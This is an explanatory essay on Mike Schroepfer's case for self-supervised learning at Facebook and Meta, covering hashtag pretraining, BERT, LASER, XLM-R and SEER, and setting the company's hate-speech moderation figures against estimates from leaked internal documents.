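# Mike Schroepfer's case for self-supervised learning at Facebook and Meta

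## Schroepfer's role and the problem of labelled data

Mike Schroepfer was chief technology officer of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) from March 2013 to 2022. He joined in 2008 from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to run engineering, and The Next Web reported his promotion in *Facebook names Mike Schroepfer as its new CTO* (2013). According to Wagner (2021), in *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*, his most central role was overseeing the AI organisation he had helped to build, which makes the software that finds and removes posts that break Facebook's rules. In 2013 the company hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, to set up its AI research laboratory, and LeCun later became its chief AI scientist. Schroepfer managed this research and presented it to the public, but did not carry it out himself.

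From 2019 Schroepfer argued that AI should learn mostly from raw data instead of from examples that people have labelled. He came to this view as the executive responsible for moderation. According to The New York Times' *Facebook’s A.I. Whiz Now Faces the Task of Cleaning It Up* (2019), he and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, originally wanted AI for recognising faces, targeting advertisements, ordering the News Feed and translating. After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, Zuckerberg asked the Applied Machine Learning team, which Schroepfer had built to turn research into products, what it could do about terrorism on Facebook. By mid-2017 the team was doing more work on detecting harmful posts than on any other task.

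### What labels cost

Most of the software available to the team came from supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled. Schroepfer explained it with cats and dogs in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, a 2020 interview. People label many photos "cat" or "dog", and a neural network trained on enough of them learns to tell the two animals apart. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses a photo's pixels to calculate a probability for each label. A training program compares those probabilities with the label a person chose, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the chosen label would get a higher probability next time. After many rounds, the network can also classify photos that nobody has labelled. Schroepfer dated the method's practical value to 2012, when a network trained this way beat all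 existing image-recognition models. A few years later, Facebook was using the technique to detect problematic images.

The drawback is that someone has to produce the labels. In 2018 Facebook was training some models on as many as 50 million images, and Facebook's *Advancing state of the art image recognition with deep learning on hashtags* said that labelling billions by hand would be unfeasible. Some labels also need an expert. Facebook AI's *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for state-of-the-art image and video classification* gives the example of thousands of plant and animal species, which an ordinary annotator could not name.

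In moderation, unlike in labelling cats and dogs, the right label can change. Schroepfer gave IEEE Spectrum the example of the sentence "I wish you were in the mosque". He said it probably meant nothing a week before the March 2019 shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, but might have been a terrible thing to say a week later. When a problem changes quickly, engineers have to assemble a new data set and retrain the model, so the speed of labelling limits how quickly the whole system can adapt.

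The Christchurch attack also exposed a different weakness in Facebook's software, which did not flag the gunman's live video. Schroepfer told The New York Times that this was because the video did not resemble the violent images the company had used to build its detectors, such as dogs attacking people or someone swinging a baseball bat. It is less clear that unlabelled data would have helped here, because first-person films of massacres were as rare among unlabelled videos as among labelled ones.

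Facebook also needed separate labelled posts for each language, because it usually trained a different hate-speech model for each one. Software identified the language of a post and passed the post to the matching model. The company's language technology worked best in English, which more than half of its users did not speak. "That's a huge problem," Schroepfer said in *How Artificial Intelligence Can—and Can't—Fix Facebook* (2018). The amount of labelling therefore grew roughly with the number of rules multiplied by the number of languages, and part of it had to be redone whenever a rule or the news changed.

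### Hashtags as rough labels

Facebook's first large attempt to get around hand labelling used labels that already existed. In May 2018, at F8, the company's annual developer conference, Schroepfer announced that its researchers had trained an image-recognition system on 3.5 billion public Instagram photos, using the users' own hashtags in place of annotations. In this approach, called weakly supervised learning, the system learns from labels that people wrote for other purposes.

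For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues chose a list of hashtags and downloaded public Instagram images with at least one of them. They merged tags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded tags not on the list. They then trained a network to predict the remaining tags from the pixels. If a photo had two tags, the target was a probability of one half for each. Because a few hashtags are extremely common, the researchers also sampled the photos so that rare tags counted for more, which raised later accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points over sampling the photos as they occur on Instagram. The largest data set had about 17,000 hashtags, and training one of the networks on it took 336 graphics processors about 22 days.

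A network that predicts hashtags is of little use in itself. The researchers treated this stage as pretraining, a first round of training on a large and general body of data. They then fine-tuned the network by replacing its last layer, which produced the hashtag probabilities, with a new one for the task they cared about, and training the whole network further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Their main test was ImageNet, a standard collection with 1.28 million training photos that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The best network named the correct category for 85.4% of test photos, a record at the time. Networks of the same design trained on ImageNet alone reached 79.8%.

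The record came from a network pretrained on 940 million photos and 1,500 hashtags, although Facebook's announcement mentioned it close to the figure of 3.5 billion photos. The researchers had picked those hashtags to match ImageNet's categories. With roughly a billion photos, pretraining on the matched hashtags gave better results on the 1,000-category test than pretraining on 17,000 hashtags, but clearly worse results on a harder test with 9,000 categories. The researchers did not have to annotate each photo, but their choice of what the network should learn to recognise still made a considerable difference.

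Hashtags are also often wrong. Manohar Paluri, who led computer vision in the Applied Machine Learning team and co-wrote the paper, gave two examples in Popular Science's *Facebook used billions of hashtagged Instagram photos to train its AI*. A photo taken near the Eiffel Tower may carry its tag without showing the tower, and a photo of a birthday party may show a cake but have no cake tag. Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by replacing some hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by around two. This is good evidence that scale makes up for random mistakes, but weaker evidence about systematic ones, because if birthday cakes are rarely tagged as cakes, the network has few correct examples to offset the errors.

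One drawback was that pretraining on hashtags, which describe what is in a picture but not where it is, seemed to make the networks worse at locating things. On a test of finding points on the human body, the score fell from 67.0% with ImageNet pretraining to 65.3% with hashtag pretraining.

Facebook's *F8 2018* (2018) stated that the company was already using the work to identify content that violated its policies. Paluri spoke of a significant improvement in accuracy on that task, but neither source gave a figure. The approach is limited for moderation because few people tag their own posts as hate speech. Facebook presented hashtags as an intermediate step and expected learning without labels to become vital in the longer term as data sets grew.

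### Learning from a hidden word

Self-supervised learning takes the training signal from the data itself. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* defines the general technique as predicting any hidden part of an input from the visible parts. For example, a model might predict a hidden word in "The dog chased the ball across the garden" from the other words.

1. A program hides one word, leaving "The dog chased the ___ across the garden", and stores "ball" as the answer.
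2. The model takes in the visible words and gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.35 to "cat", 0.20 to "ball", 0.05 to "car" and less to everything else.
3. The program compares this with the hidden word. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Had the model given "ball" a probability of 0.60, the penalty would have been 0.51, and with complete certainty it would have been zero.
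4. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the penalty.
5. The program repeats all this with other words and other sentences, many millions of times.

"Cat" was a reasonable answer, and a model can't learn much from any single sentence. But over a very large body of text, the penalty keeps falling only if the parameters come to reflect which words go together, how grammar constrains them, and a good deal about what they refer to. Nobody has to label the text because the computer created the test, so "it actually knows the answer", as Schroepfer told IEEE Spectrum.

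The best-known early system of this kind was Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. They selected 15% of the pieces in each passage for the model to predict. They replaced four in five of these with a blank marker, and either replaced the rest with random pieces or left them unchanged. They didn't always use the marker because it never appears once the model is in use, and a model trained only on blanks would have been poorly prepared for ordinary text. They also trained BERT to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The text itself supplied the answers for both tasks, so nobody had to label them. Schroepfer used BERT as his example when he explained the method at F8 in 2019, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry.

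Fine-tuning then works much as it did with hashtags. To build a hate-speech detector, engineers would add a small output layer with two results, "hate speech" and "not hate speech", and train the model further on posts that people had labelled. This labelled set can be much smaller, since the model no longer has to learn the language from it. The eight language tasks for which Devlin and colleagues listed their results side by side had labelled sets ranging from about 2,500 examples to 392,000. BERT beat the best earlier system by 8.4 percentage points on the smallest set and by 4.6 on the largest. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if pretraining makes up for missing labels.

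Self-supervised learning reduces the need for labels but does not eliminate it. VentureBeat's *Believe it or not, Facebook is using AI to reduce abuse*, a report from the 2019 conference, described Facebook's version as combining unlabelled data with small amounts of labelled data. Moderation seems to need some labels, because Facebook decides what counts as hate speech and a model cannot recover that decision from the way people write. When the definition changes, someone still has to label examples under the new one. A later paper on hashtag training, *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, describes the trade-off more generally: self-supervised pretraining scales to billions of examples relatively easily but receives hardly any information about what the examples mean, and hashtags fall somewhere in between.

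### The idea before 2019

Schroepfer had written about learning without labels earlier, when it was usually called unsupervised or predictive learning. In November 2015, *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Schroepfer, 2015) defined it as the ability to understand what will happen in the future "by learning from observation". His example was a system from LeCun's laboratory that watched precariously stacked blocks and predicted whether they would fall. It was right 90% of the time, which he called better than most people. This seems to be his only published remark on the subject before 2019. There is little basis for reading his later argument into the post, because its discussion of the subject does not mention the cost of labels, moderation or how the researchers trained the system.

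The sustained advocacy came from LeCun. The Register's *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence* (2016) reported that September that he really wanted to crack unsupervised learning. That December, at NIPS, the field's main research conference, he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as only the cherry. Slides by LeCun (2017) called predictive learning "the missing link" between existing AI and common sense.

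Part of LeCun's reasoning, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) relates it, was that the number of examples a large model needs depends on how much information it has to predict for each one. A label of "cat" or "dog" carries at most one bit. The photo itself holds millions, so a model that had to predict parts of the photo would have far more to learn from. Researchers in reinforcement learning were not persuaded, and some at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. LeCun wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as children do, whereas Schroepfer's later concern was that he had too few labels for moderating posts.

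In 2018 LeCun began to favour the term "self-supervised". In February 2019, he told a chip design conference in San Francisco that "the future is self-supervised learning", by which he meant enormous networks trained on enormous amounts of data. He added that the method did not yet work well for signals such as video. A model filling in a missing word can give a probability to each of 30,000 candidates, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a film.

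## The 2019 keynote and moderation in many languages, 2019 to 2021

Schroepfer began speaking publicly about self-supervised learning less than three months after LeCun's talk in San Francisco. On 1 May 2019 he opened the second day of F8 with a half-hour keynote and spent about ten minutes of it on language and translation. Slator, which published the fullest report of the speech, quoted him as calling supervised learning "the basic technology" behind most of the previous five years' progress. He proposed instead training a model on hidden words in a large collection of text, "say 80 million documents".

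He described a different self-supervised method, called back-translation, as already in production. Translation programs usually learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are scarce for many languages. With back-translation, engineers start with ordinary text in one language, such as Hindi, and use an existing program, which may be quite poor, to translate each sentence into English. They then train a new English-to-Hindi program, using the machine's English as the input and the original Hindi as the correct output. Because people wrote the Hindi, the new program learns to produce natural sentences even if the English is clumsy.

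According to Slator, Schroepfer said Facebook was using this method against misinformation and coordinated interference in the Indian elections then under way. VentureBeat attributed a similar claim to Manohar Paluri, then a director of AI at Facebook, who spoke after him. Both men may have made it. Neither report gives a figure for what the software caught in India, so the example is evidence that Facebook used the method, but not that it worked.

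Schroepfer reported that Facebook's software had found 51.6% of the hate speech and 14.9% of the harassment that the company acted on, and that users had reported the rest. These figures, known as proactive rates, leave out any posts that nobody found. "We are a long way from perfect here," he said, according to Synced's *AI @Facebook F8*. He said this was because the technology was not smart enough, the company had not put it to use properly, or clever people had found a way around it.

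In its summary of the day's talks, Facebook (2019) described Schroepfer as optimistic about advances "on the horizon" in self-supervised and semi-supervised learning. Paluri, not Schroepfer, argued that self-supervision was already producing real gains, and most of the numbers the press reported came from Paluri's talk or from a research post published the same day.

### The evidence of May 2019

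Eight Facebook employees signed that post, including Paluri but not Schroepfer. *Advancing self-supervision, CV, NLP to keep our platforms safe* (Auli, Feiszli and colleagues, 2019) gave one result for self-supervised learning in speech and one in text.

For speech, the researchers made several versions of an audio clip with one section changed and trained a model to pick out the correct version. They made the task harder by asking the model to predict further and further ahead. This audio didn't need to be transcribed. They then trained the final speech recogniser on 80 hours of transcribed recordings. Deep Speech 2, which they called the previous best comparable system, had needed about 12,000 hours, 150 times as much. The new system's word error rate, roughly the share of words a recogniser gets wrong, was 9% lower. If that is a relative reduction, as is usual, a system that made 10 mistakes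 in every 100 words would now make about nine. Some of the gain may come from other differences in design, because the comparison was between two complete systems.

The text result is closer to moderation. Auli and colleagues pretrained a model to predict hidden words, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples for tasks such as identifying hate speech. In internal tests it matched the accuracy of fully supervised models with a tenth of the labelled data, or made 20% fewer errors with the same amount. If a supervised model misjudged 10 posts in every 100, for example, the pretrained model would misjudge eight when given the same labelled data. This supports Schroepfer's point about the cost of labels fairly directly. But the post reporting these results did not give the tests' size, languages or error rates, and outsiders could not repeat them.

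The post's most striking result from a deployed system came from weakly supervised learning. Auli and colleagues trained a video model on more than 65 million public Instagram videos, with hashtags as labels, and reported that the approach had improved detection rates for bullying by almost 85%. They also wrote that most of Facebook's systems still relied on supervised training, and credited LeCun with discussing self-supervision "for years".

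### LASER and translated sentences

Even if it needed only a tenth as many labels, Facebook would still have to label posts in every language. Cross-lingual transfer reduces labelling further, because engineers train a classifier on labelled posts in one language and then use it in others. Facebook's main example of this at F8 was LASER, a system that covers 93 languages.

Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, built LASER from two networks. An encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder translates the sentence into English or Spanish with no information about the original except those numbers. The encoder is not given the sentence's language. To make the translation possible, it has to store the meaning in a form the decoder can use whatever the source language, so a Turkish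 sentence and its Russian equivalent end up with similar embeddings. After training, the researchers discard the decoder. They can then train a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled English sentences and apply it unchanged to the embeddings of Turkish ones.

LASER was trained on 223 million pairs of translated sentences from sources such as European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents and film subtitles, so it was not self-supervised. It did not need hate-speech labels in each language, but it learned from translations that people had made for other purposes, much as the image networks of 2018 learned from hashtags. Auli and colleagues discussed LASER separately from self-supervision. Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019), an unsigned company post, conflated the two. It credited self-supervised learning with helping Facebook to understand posts "without translating each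 sentence", which is how the research post had described the shared embeddings.

LASER worked best where translations were plentiful. Artetxe and Schwenk tested whether it could find a sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates by picking the closest embedding. It was wrong about 1% of the time for German, which had 8.7 million training sentences. For Amharic, a major Ethiopian language with 88,000 training sentences, it was wrong 55% to 61% of the time, even though that test had only 168 candidates. The error rate was below 10% for 48 languages and above 50% for 15. Oromo, another major Ethiopian language, was not among LASER's 93 languages.

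It is also unclear how much Facebook relied on LASER in 2019. VentureBeat listed a 93-language model among the systems in production, but Auli and colleagues wrote that the approach "will improve" moderation. The method they described as already deployed was an older one that matched single words across languages.

### XLM-R and untranslated text

In November 2019 Facebook researchers published a multilingual model that fit the definition of self-supervised learning. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R to predict hidden words in more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, without using translated pairs. One version of an earlier Facebook model, XLM, also learned from translations, and they called that part of its training "supervised".

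The reason a model connects languages without being shown translations is less obvious. XLM-R uses one set of parameters and one vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces for all its languages. Conneau and colleagues also cited evidence that models trained separately on different languages arrive at similar internal representations, which may explain part of the effect.

Conneau and colleagues tested transfer on XNLI, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning on English examples only, XLM-R classified 89.1% of the English pairs correctly, 73.9% of the Swahili ones and 73.8% of the Urdu ones. LASER had scored 73.9%, 62.2% and 61.0% on the same languages. The comparison is not quite equal, because they used some labelled examples in the other languages to choose the best version of XLM-R. Still,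 the results are good evidence that untranslated text can support transfer, although accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in Swahili and Urdu than in English.

Adding languages also lowered accuracy when the model's size stayed fixed. Going from seven languages to 100 reduced average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%. The researchers called this the "curse of multilinguality". Languages with little text benefit from related ones at first, but beyond a certain point the model has too few parameters to handle all of them well. A larger model eases the problem.

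The researchers also sampled each language in proportion to its number of sentences raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 1,000 times as many sentences as another appeared only about eight times as often. This gave rare languages a larger share of the training but couldn't supply new text in them. The English portion was 300.8 gibibytes, the Amharic 0.8 and the Oromo 0.1. Conneau and colleagues estimated that a model like BERT usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text, and the Oromo portion was only about 100. Self-supervised learning had removed much of the need for labels, but it still needed text, which was also scarce in some languages.

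Meta's announcement, *XLM-R*, named hate-speech detection as a potential application of the model and presented the work as a step towards using one model for many languages. It also said people posted on Facebook in more than 160 languages, so at least 60 were outside the model's training data.

### Schroepfer's fullest argument

Schroepfer explained his view at greatest length in a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum. He called supervised learning "amazingly effective" but limited by how fast people could label data. With self-supervision, he said, the company could use as much raw text as it could find and store. He compared self-supervision to the way children explore the world, and said it had revolutionised language understanding in the previous two years.

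He then described a multilingual model, "one box" that could classify text in 40 languages as hate speech or not. Earlier versions had performed worse than every single-language model. The new one, he said, worked as well as the English model and was "so much better" in languages without enough data. He did not give figures, but Conneau and colleagues had published a comparison with similar results. They trained seven single-language models and one joint model, which received the task's training examples in all seven languages. The joint model beat the separate ones by 0.5 percentage points in English, 4.9 in Swahili and 6.4 in Urdu. Those training examples were machine translations of a labelled English set, so the gain came from sharing labels across languages as well as from pretraining.

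When IEEE Spectrum's interviewer asked what else excited him, Schroepfer brought up the 40-language model, but he did not say it was self-supervised. He had linked self-supervised learning to moderation more directly in May 2020. VentureBeat reported then that he attributed a rise in the proactive rate for hate speech, from 80.2% to 88.8% in one quarter, to advances in language models like XLM.

Schroepfer also said that Facebook often had to make a new model 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more efficient before using it. This may have reduced its accuracy, so a published score does not show how well the deployed version worked. He did not expect a fully automated system "anytime soon". Facebook had about 35,000 people working on safety and content review, and he said that its goal was not to reduce that number. Better software would take over more of the routine work, leaving people the cases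 that could need an hour of research, and would spare moderators some of the worst images.

### What Schroepfer credited for the rising figures

In *Where AI fits in the battle against hate speech*, published on 19 November, Schroepfer (2020) wrote that software had been first to spot a little under a quarter of the hate speech that Facebook and Instagram took down in 2017, and about 95% by late 2020. He attributed the newer systems to advances in self-supervised, multimodal and multilingual learning. (A multimodal model judges several kinds of content together, such as a photo and its caption.) In a company post the same day, Facebook (2020) credited XLM and two more recent systems, RIO and Linformer.

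Three months later, Schroepfer gave a different explanation in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, dated 11 February 2021. He put the proactive rate at 24% in late 2017 and 97% in the last three months of 2020, and credited better training data, features and models. For the gains in languages such as Spanish and Arabic, he singled out Linformer, a design that lets engineers train models on longer pieces of text, and RIO, which keeps learning from new posts. He did not mention self-supervision. It may still have contributed, since engineers can pretrain a model of almost any design on hidden words, but the post is weak support for the claim that it was the main cause. Spanish and Arabic are also widely spoken, so the gains he described are little evidence of progress in languages with few examples.

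Schroepfer made his broadest claim in August 2021, when he told reporters that many of the most important parts of Facebook's AI systems rested on techniques like self-supervision, which had seemed far off only a few years earlier. Such systems could still use labels, since fine-tuning needs them. In the same remarks he recommended reinforcement learning, the method behind RIO and the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, for new problems with little good training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook’s AI Advancements Are Improving Hate Speech* (2021), RIO guides a model to learn from millions of current posts instead of a fixed data set. By then Facebook had more than one way to address the shortage that Schroepfer had described in 2019.

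### The leaked estimates

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began reporting on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to US regulators and Congress. Other news organisations followed in October. The Journal's article on Facebook's AI, which Fox Business published in part as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, included employees' estimates that the company removed only a low-single-digit percentage of the hate speech that broke its rules.

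Other estimates in the documents were based on views instead of posts. In mid-2019, around the time of the F8 keynote, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought Facebook would find it very difficult to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, a month after Schroepfer announced the 97% proactive rate, another team estimated that the share was 3% to 5%.

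Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose, for example, that users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40. Its software finds 39 of those 40 before anyone complains, and a user reports the other. Suppose also that people view hateful posts 5,000 times, out of 10 million views of all content.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 39 of the 40 removed posts | 97.5% |
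| Removal rate | 40 of the 1,000 hateful posts | 4% |
| Prevalence | 5,000 of 10 million views | 0.05% |

The proactive rate can also rise when the software has not improved. If user reports had led to 13 removals instead of one, Facebook would have removed 52 posts, 39 of them proactively, for a rate of 75%. By ignoring 12 of those reports, the company would raise the rate to 97.5% while removing fewer posts. Something like this seems to have happened. According to Fox Business, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints about two years earlier and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was. It is unclear how much of the rise from 24% to 97% this explains.

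### Missing languages

The documents also showed that Facebook still lacked classifiers for some languages. Culliford and Heath (2021) reported in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* that in 2020 the company had no classifiers for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, although it considered Ethiopia at high risk of violence. The Wire reported that staff and outside researchers had repeatedly pointed out that Facebook lacked one for Assamese before the 2021 elections in the Indian state of Assam.

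Facebook disputed part of this account. According to a document apparently from 2021, anti-Muslim posts went unflagged because of a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers", but a spokesperson told Culliford and Heath that the company had added hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. She said it now also had them for Amharic, Oromo and Urdu, though not for Pashto. The company said it used AI to identify hate speech in more than 50 languages, but declined to say in how many countries it had no working classifier.

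These gaps are a problem for the idea that a model trained in one language would soon cover the rest, but they don't show that cross-lingual transfer had failed. Facebook chose where to deploy AI partly by market size and partly by a country's risks, so some languages may have had low priority. Iyengar, in *Facebook has language blind spots around the world*, described a plan to extend automated systems to more than a dozen languages in the first half of 2021, including Amharic and Oromo. Haugen said that Facebook usually added a language "under crisis conditions". Even a classifier trained without labelled Oromo posts needs some for testing, and people who know Oromo have to label them.

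Facebook did have software and moderators for Arabic, so the problem there was different. One internal author argued for treating Arabic as a family of languages, many of them mutually incomprehensible. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* reports that, according to one document, Facebook relied too heavily on automated filters in the Middle East, and these produced many false positives. According to another, human moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Decisions like these would make poor labels for training a model.

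### Rosen's reply

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, answered the reports in October with *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He argued that prevalence mattered most, because it measured how much hate speech people saw, and that removals were the wrong measure. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Facebook removed a post automatically only when its software was very confident, since a lower threshold would also remove posts by people who were condemning hate speech or describing their experience of it. When the software was less certain, Facebook could show the post to fewer people. Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and he offered no alternative to the employees' estimates of the share of hate speech removed.

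His argument about prevalence is reasonable, and it makes a low removal rate weaker evidence that the software is useless. In the invented example, if Facebook left the other 960 posts up but halved the views of hateful posts, prevalence would fall to 0.025% and the removal rate would stay at 4%. Because prevalence can fall without more removals, a drop is hard to credit to any one technique. Rosen attributed a significant portion of the drop to improved and expanded AI systems, but did not separate self-supervised models from the rest. The following month, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) also credited changes that reduced problematic content in the News Feed.

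A low percentage can still mean a great many views. When Facebook first published the measure in 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, calculated that hate speech could be getting as many as 10 billion views a week, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook replied that people should not use the figure to make assumptions about the average user's experience. Overall prevalence also doesn't show how common hate speech is in a particular language. If a language accounted for 1% of all views and hate speech made up 1% of those, 20 times the overall rate, it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the total. Prevalence could therefore fall by half across Facebook while hate speech in Amharic or Oromo stayed as common as before.

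## SEER and the announcements of March 2021

Until 2021, most of Facebook's evidence for self-supervised learning came from text and speech. On 4 March 2021 the company published its main evidence that it could also work for images. LeCun and Ishan Misra, a research scientist at the company, signed an essay on the Meta AI website. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (Goyal, Caron and colleagues, 2021) described SEER, an image model whose name is short for "self-supervised". The company called the model's performance "a major breakthrough" in an unsigned post, *SEER* (Meta AI, 2021). Schroepfer signed none of the three and seems to have said nothing in public about SEER, so SEER is best treated as the work of an organisation he oversaw.

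### LeCun and Misra's essay

Like Schroepfer, LeCun and Misra saw labels as a bottleneck, but they wanted more than cheaper training. They asked how a person can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when systems trained on thousands of hours of human driving still could not drive fully autonomously.

LeCun and Misra answered that people already know a great deal about how the world works, much of which they learn as babies by watching. They called this common sense the "dark matter" of AI, and hypothesised that a machine might acquire something similar by predicting hidden parts of what it observes. SEER is little evidence either way, because its tests measured how well it recognised and located things in photos, not whether it could anticipate what would happen next.

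They conceded that self-supervised learning had not yet improved computer vision as much as language processing. The reason was that nobody can list every set of pixels that might fill a gap in a photo. Even a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has more than 10^1,849 possible versions. LeCun had given the same reason for video in 2019.

LeCun and Misra therefore favoured a task that avoids predicting pixels. Training adjusts a network to produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same photo. This task has an easy but useless solution, called collapse, in which the network gives every photo the same embedding. Contrastive learning prevents collapse by also pushing apart the embeddings of pairs of different photos. LeCun and Misra considered it very inefficient because photos can differ in so many ways that no manageable set of pairs covers them all.

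### How SwAV works

SEER used a method that does without such pairs. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, had introduced it as SwAV, for "swapping assignments between views". It sorts photos into clusters, which are groups that nobody has named or defined in advance. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A program takes a batch of photos (8,192 for SEER) and makes altered views of each one, for example by cropping it in different places and changing its colours.
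2. The network turns each view into an embedding.
3. The program compares each embedding with a list of prototypes. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents one cluster, and SEER had about 16,000 of them.
4. The program assigns each view to the clusters it matches best, often dividing it between several. It has to spread the batch evenly over all the clusters.
5. The network predicts the second view's clusters from the first view's embedding, and the first view's clusters from the second view's embedding.
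6. The program adjusts the network and the prototypes slightly, to make both predictions more accurate.

Suppose one crop shows a dog's head and the other shows its legs and tail. The two crops may have no pixels in common, so the network can predict the cluster of one from the other only if the embeddings reflect something the crops share, such as showing parts of a dog.

The even spread in step 4 is meant to prevent collapse. If every photo could go into the same cluster, the network would make perfect predictions and learn nothing. With 12 photos and three clusters, each cluster must instead receive four photos' worth of assignments. The program also smooths the assignments. Caron and colleagues kept the smoothing low because they found that too much of it divided every photo equally among all the clusters, and the embeddings collapsed anyway.

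For one photo with two views, training minimises this loss:

L = ℓ(f₁, y₂) + ℓ(f₂, y₁), where ℓ(f, y) = −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ

Here f₁ and f₂ are the embeddings of the two views, and y₁ and y₂ are their cluster assignments. For each cluster k, yₖ is the share of an assignment that goes to that cluster, and pₖ is the probability that the network gives it from f. This probability is proportional to exp(f·vₖ/τ), where vₖ is the cluster's prototype and f·vₖ measures how well the embedding matches it. The constant τ, which was 0.1 in SEER, controls how sharply the probability is concentrated on the best match.

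The penalty works much as it does for a hidden word. Suppose the second view belongs 90% to cluster A and 10% to cluster B. If the network, given the first view, puts 60% on A and 30% on B, the first term is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.3, or about 0.58. If it puts only 20% on A and still 30% on B, the term rises to about 1.57.

Many earlier clustering methods had to go through a whole collection of photos before assigning any of them to a cluster. SwAV assigns photos within each batch, so a network can learn from a stream of photos in a single pass.

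### A billion Instagram photos

Goyal and colleagues pretrained a network with 1.3 billion parameters on one billion random public Instagram images, excluding those from the European Union. They did not filter the images by hashtag or remove duplicates. Training went through the images about once, which took 512 graphics processors 30 days, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's new computer vision model achieves state-of-the-art performance*. The images were random only in that the researchers had not selected them; Instagram's users had chosen what to photograph and post.

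The researchers then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos, and it named the correct category for 84.2% of the test photos. Only the pretraining excluded ImageNet, although Kahn (2021), in *Facebook says its new Instagram-trained A.I. represents a big leap forward*, wrote that SEER had achieved this result without training on ImageNet.

The best earlier self-supervised model, Google's SimCLRv2, had reached 83.1%. It was smaller, with 795 million parameters, but size does not explain the whole difference, because a 693-million-parameter version of SEER reached 83.8%. SimCLRv2 was trained on ImageNet photos with the labels removed. SEER used nearly 800 times as many images, but SimCLRv2's closely resembled those in the test. SEER is good evidence that self-supervised learning can work without a carefully chosen collection, but this comparison suggests that a well-matched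 collection can make up for being much smaller.

SEER may not have needed the full billion photos. When Goyal and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, two smaller networks did well with only about ten times as many different photos as ImageNet contains.

On some other tasks, SEER had a larger advantage over pretraining with labels. The researchers took three networks of the same design, froze them (left their parameters unchanged), and trained only a simple classifier on top to recognise types of scene. The network pretrained on ImageNet with labels scored 56.0%. A second, pretrained with SwAV on the same photos without labels, scored 59.9%, and a third, pretrained on the Instagram photos, scored 61.9%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the change in training method, and the rest from the change of photos. On telling plant and animal species apart, however, the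 three networks scored 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.2%.

Outsiders could not repeat the main experiment. Facebook released VISSL, the software library behind SEER, but kept the photos and the trained model to itself, partly because the model might contain unintended biases. VentureBeat asked whether Instagram users had been able to opt out, and Goyal replied that the company discloses in its data policy that it uses their pictures for research. LeCun told Kahn that removing a bias from such a model might require further training on a smaller, curated data set. That would bring back some of the curation that SEER had avoided.

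### SEER compared with hashtags

The company post described SEER as learning from random images "without the need for careful curation and labeling". This is accurate for the pretraining, although the researchers had chosen the network's layout through a search on ImageNet's labelled photos. In Goyal and colleagues' paper, the networks that Facebook had pretrained on hashtags in 2018 still did better on ImageNet.

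| Pretraining | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 million | 79.6% |
| SwAV, random photos | 91 million | 81.6% |
| Hashtags | 91 million | 82.6% |
| SwAV, random photos (largest SEER) | 1.3 billion | 84.2% |
| Hashtags (largest network) | 831 million | 85.4% |

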